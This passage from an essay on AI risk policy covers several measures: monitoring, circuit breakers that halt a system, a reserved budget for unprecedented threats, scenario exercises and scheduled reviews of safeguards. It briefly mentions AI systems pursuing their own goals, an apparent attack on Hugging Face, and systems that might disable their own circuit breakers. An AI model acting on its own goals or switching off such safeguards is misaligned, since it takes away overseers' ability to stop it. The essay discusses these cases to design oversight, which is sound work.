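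The objection rules out relying on recovery, but resilience also includes measures that work earlier. Monitoring can reveal an agent's unauthorised actions while they are still minor. The Future Society recommends automatic *circuit breakers*, which stop a system when it crosses a set limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. These could help prevent irreversible harm if the system cannot disable them and the warning signs come in time. For a danger that might give no warning, only precautions taken before the system runs can help, and choosing them requires some estimate of the risk, even a poor one.

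### Keeping room for threats without precedent

An organisation that divides its effort according to past harm will give almost none to new threats. Cases of AI pursuing its own goals made up less than 1% of the AI Incident Database in January 2025. If a regulator had divided 50 investigators in proportion to the incidents in the database, the problem would have received less than half of one investigator's time 18 months before the attack on Hugging Face.

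One remedy is to reserve a fixed share of staff and money, perhaps a tenth, for threats that have no record of past harm. No formula gives the right share, because the evidence that would determine it does not exist. But fixing the share prevents urgent everyday incidents from using it up. It also makes campaigners argue about which threats deserve the money, since proposing more of them does not increase the total. The team should spend it mostly on finding out whether a threat is real, for example by building a test that could show the first step toward it. A threat can compete for the ordinary budget once a test detects that step, and should make way for another if good tests repeatedly fail to detect it.

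Scenario exercises can prepare people for threats whose cause they have not foreseen. The organisers choose a consequence, such as a hospital losing all its software for three days, and don't tell participants what caused it. Staff must decide what to shut down, whom to call and how to keep treating patients. Repeating the exercise with a different cause shows whether their plan depended on a guess about the cause. These exercises don't show how likely the event is, and a vivid one may leave participants more frightened than the evidence warrants. Organisers should therefore record what broke and how long repairs took, and leave judgements of probability to people who have looked at the evidence.

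Each decision needs a review date, because the danger may pass or the system may change after it was judged safe. A yearly review is not enough for AI, so a developer should also review the decision whenever it releases a new model, gives an existing one new tools or sells it to a new kind of customer. At each review, it should compare what it expected with what happened, and write down what result would lead it to relax or tighten the precaution next time. It must also decide in advance what happens if nobody holds the review. If a safeguard imposes little burden and protects against an irreversible harm, it should stay in place until someone decides to remove it. A burdensome restriction based on weak evidence should expire unless someone can justify renewing it.
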